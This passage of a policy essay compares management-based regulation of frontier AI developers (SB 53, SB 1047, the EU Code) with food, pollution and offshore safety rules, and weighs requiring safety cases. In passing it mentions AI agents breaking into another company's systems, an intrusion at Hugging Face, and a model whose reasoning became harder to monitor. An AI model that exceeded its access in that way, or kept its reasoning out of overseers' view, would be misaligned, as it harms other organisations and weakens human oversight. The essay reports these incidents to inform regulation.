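They could also vary the duties with the danger. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, defend flexible AI regulation but think duties should differ between companies. They compare regulation to a dog's leash, which should be stronger for a large dog or one that has bitten someone. For an AI system with a bad record, they suggest more frequent monitoring, greater disclosure of test results or even a requirement that a regulator approve the company's plan. Under the three state laws, a large developer whose AI agents have broken into another company's systems has the same duties as one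 with a clean record.

### Requiring a plan and leaving its content to the company

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three ways to regulate a company. Officials can tell it which equipment or methods to use, or set a result it must achieve, such as keeping pollution below a limit. Under *management-based regulation*, they instead require it to study its own risks and plan how to control them, but let it decide much of what the plan contains.

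American food safety rules work this way under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A company that makes cooked chicken has to list what could contaminate its product at each stage. It might identify cooking as the point where it can kill bacteria, set a minimum temperature, decide how often to measure it, and write down what staff must do if the oven is too cool. It must also keep records for inspectors.

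A frontier AI safety framework has much the same structure, with a capability threshold in place of the minimum temperature.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the case for this approach is strongest when officials can't set a target because they can't cheaply measure the result they care about, and companies also differ too much, or change too quickly, for one set of methods to suit them all.

Management-based laws vary in how much they demand. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires companies to write a plan for using less of them, but companies don't have to carry out the plan or make it public. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and follow them. But Massachusetts requires a state-authorized planner to certify that each plan meets the state's criteria, while none of the three state AI laws requires anyone outside the company to approve a framework.

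### What happened in pollution, food and chemical safety

The best evidence comes from the 1990s, when 14 states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 factories nationwide and compared those under the new rules with the rest. The factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The Transportation Research Board puts the difference at about 30 percent after controlling for other factors.

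After six years, the factories in states with planning rules no longer showed a statistically significant advantage. They might have made the easy changes first, or managers might have begun to treat planning as paperwork. The outcome data also came from the factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar programs, warns that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

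The evidence on food is mixed. In *Economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year. They applied difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one over the same period, to national data on foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008.

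Coglianese and Lazer report early figures showing that government samples of meat and poultry contained *Salmonella* 10 to 60 percent less often after HACCP began, depending on the product. They caution that such before-and-after comparisons do not rule out other causes.

A later study, Chui, Webb and colleagues' *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly* (2009), examined 27,790 hospital stays between 1991 and 2004. Nationally, the hospitalization rate fell by roughly 5 percent a year both before and after the rule took effect in 1997. The decline sped up on the Pacific coast but stopped in one group of southern states. The study had no unregulated group for comparison, so the rate might have fallen more slowly without the rule.

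The evidence on industrial accidents is even weaker. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA adopted its planning rule only in 1992, halfway through that period. Norway's offshore safety regulator, which relies heavily on companies' own safety plans, estimates that the risk of a major oil or gas accident fell by about half in a decade. The Transportation Research Board notes that major accidents are too rare for anyone to verify this estimate, and that nobody knows how much of any improvement came from the rules.

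Many companies also planned badly. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44 of them, usually because the plant's analysis of its own hazards was incomplete. The department had inspectors at these plants continuously, but Coglianese and Lazer explain that the inspectors could judge only whether staff followed a plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices said that reviewing every plan could take up to five more years.

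The Illinois audit has the same limit. An auditor could confirm for years that a developer was following its framework, even if the framework missed an important risk.

### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

Frontier AI clearly meets the first of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions. Officials can't measure whether a law has reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from, say, one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 a year, because years without a catastrophe are likely either way.

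The second condition holds mainly because the technology changes quickly. A test designed for chatbots in 2024 is of little use for teams of agents in 2026. But only a few frontier developers exist at any one time, and they use broadly similar methods. OSHA's rule covers more than 25,000 facilities, so officials cannot study each one closely. A regulator overseeing a dozen AI developers could examine every company's plan before a release if it had enough experts. Canada already reviews fish processors this way, approving their safety plans in advance, while the United States, with fewer resources for each processor, checks the plans afterward.

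Three other features of food safety are missing in AI.

Scientists can establish what temperature kills *Salmonella*, so an expert can tell whether a company has chosen a safe one. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence that a model scoring below 60 percent on a biology test is safe to release.

Under a management-based law, regulators most need evidence of whether companies' plans work, and a narrow incident rule deprives them of it. The Department of Agriculture combined HACCP with tests for *Salmonella* and limits on how much a plant's samples could contain, so inspectors could discover that a plan was failing even if it looked good on paper. For rare disasters, the Transportation Research Board recommends collecting data on near misses, and the US offshore regulator set up a confidential system for reporting them. The Hugging Face intrusion was a near miss, but California officials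 concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

A food company has a strong private incentive to keep its products safe, because it soon loses customers if it makes them ill. An AI developer also loses customers if its products are unreliable, but much of the cost of a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, which is an expected cost to the public of $10 million a year. A developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $5 million a year would be worthwhile for the public but not for the company.

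Management-based regulation may still be the best choice for frontier AI, because the alternatives require knowledge that officials don't have either. But the research does not support relying on companies' plans alone. It found benefits in fields where the dangers were better understood, and even there the benefits could fade and many plans were poor.

### How close the laws come to requiring a safety case

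Britain and Norway also let offshore oil and gas companies write their own plans, but require more justification for them. According to the Transportation Research Board, an operator has to make a convincing case that it will carry out its plan and that the plan will work. Regulators review the proposal, meet the operator to suggest improvements and later send specialists to check that managers are doing what they promised. To do this, both countries had to hire engineers and other experts in place of inspectors who worked from checklists.

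| Part of a safety-case system | SB 1047 | The three state laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the particular model | Detailed test records | Published summaries | All relevant results, sent to the AI Office |
| Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Partly, in the yearly compliance statement | No | Yes, in the Model Report |
| Official review of the argument | Only in a lawsuit | No | Yes, possibly after release |
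| Official acceptance before release | No | No | No |

The Code comes closest, because the provider must explain to the AI Office why it judged the risk acceptable. A state could require something similar without setting test scores. It could ask each large developer to state what its model cannot do or what its safeguards prevent, give the evidence, and explain what would prove the claim wrong.

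Requiring a safety case would shift the burden of uncertainty to the developer. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated a lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason not to apply certain safeguards. In a safety case, a missing test would be a gap in the developer's argument, and the developer would have to apply the safeguards, develop a better test or give another good reason why the model was safe.

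Requiring official acceptance before release would be demanding but feasible. Suppose 12 developers each release four major models a year, and three officials spend six weeks reviewing each model. The 48 reviews would take 864 staff-weeks. If each of the AI Office's 36 evaluation staff works 44 weeks a year, they have 1,584 staff-weeks in total, so the reviews would take more than half their time and leave less for testing models or investigating incidents. Each release might also wait six weeks, which could delay safety improvements as well as new risks.

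Safety cases can also reduce what the public learns. In the North Sea they are not public documents, and the Transportation Research Board found that the public had little opportunity to take part. A state that adopted safety cases could still keep SB 53's requirement to publish frameworks and summaries.

### Who should set the standard while the science is immature

Anthropic gave one of the clearest defenses of developer discretion in 2024, when it objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that nobody yet knew which tests worked. Coglianese and Crum argue more broadly that AI systems have too many uses and change too quickly for officials to write detailed rules in advance, and that developers know more about their own systems than a regulator does. A fixed rule can also fail at its purpose. If a law banned developers from using data on race, a model could still learn to discriminate by using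 postal codes, and without the race data the developer would find the discrimination harder to detect.

This is a good argument for letting developers choose their methods. If California had written the best cyber test of 2024 into law, companies might now be spending money on a test that every leading model passes.

Martino Lena objects that developers are also making choices that better science could not settle. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurements could show how often monitoring fails, but somebody would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable.

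The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Martino Lena also considers fixed safety standards unrealistic for now. Coglianese and Crum insist that a leash protects people only if someone holds it, and they accept specific rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to direct a user who asks about self-harm to a crisis line. Anthropic has since proposed federal oversight.

People still dispute who should decide how much risk the public bears. Immature science is a weak reason to leave that decision to developers. A developer may know best how likely its model is to help an attacker, but it has no special knowledge of whether the benefits justify a one in 1,000 chance of a major attack, and it profits from the release.

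Discretion is easier to defend if it is temporary. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather the evidence that later regulation will need. By that standard, the law should produce information that lets officials compare developers and learn which safeguards work. But SB 53 allows developers to publish redacted summaries, requires no common tests and excludes most near misses from mandatory reporting, so California could still lack the evidence to write a better law after years of following this one.

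The Food and Drug Administration uses a compromise between fixed rules and full discretion. It publishes detailed guidance that companies do not have to follow, but a company that chooses its own safety limits must show scientifically that they are adequate. An AI regulator could likewise publish default capability thresholds and safeguards, update them every few months, and let a developer depart from them if it could show that its own were at least as protective. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may come to treat such guidance as binding and lose the flexibility the law meant to give them. The regulator would also have to choose the first thresholds while experts still disagree about them, though it could correct a bad choice much faster than a legislature.
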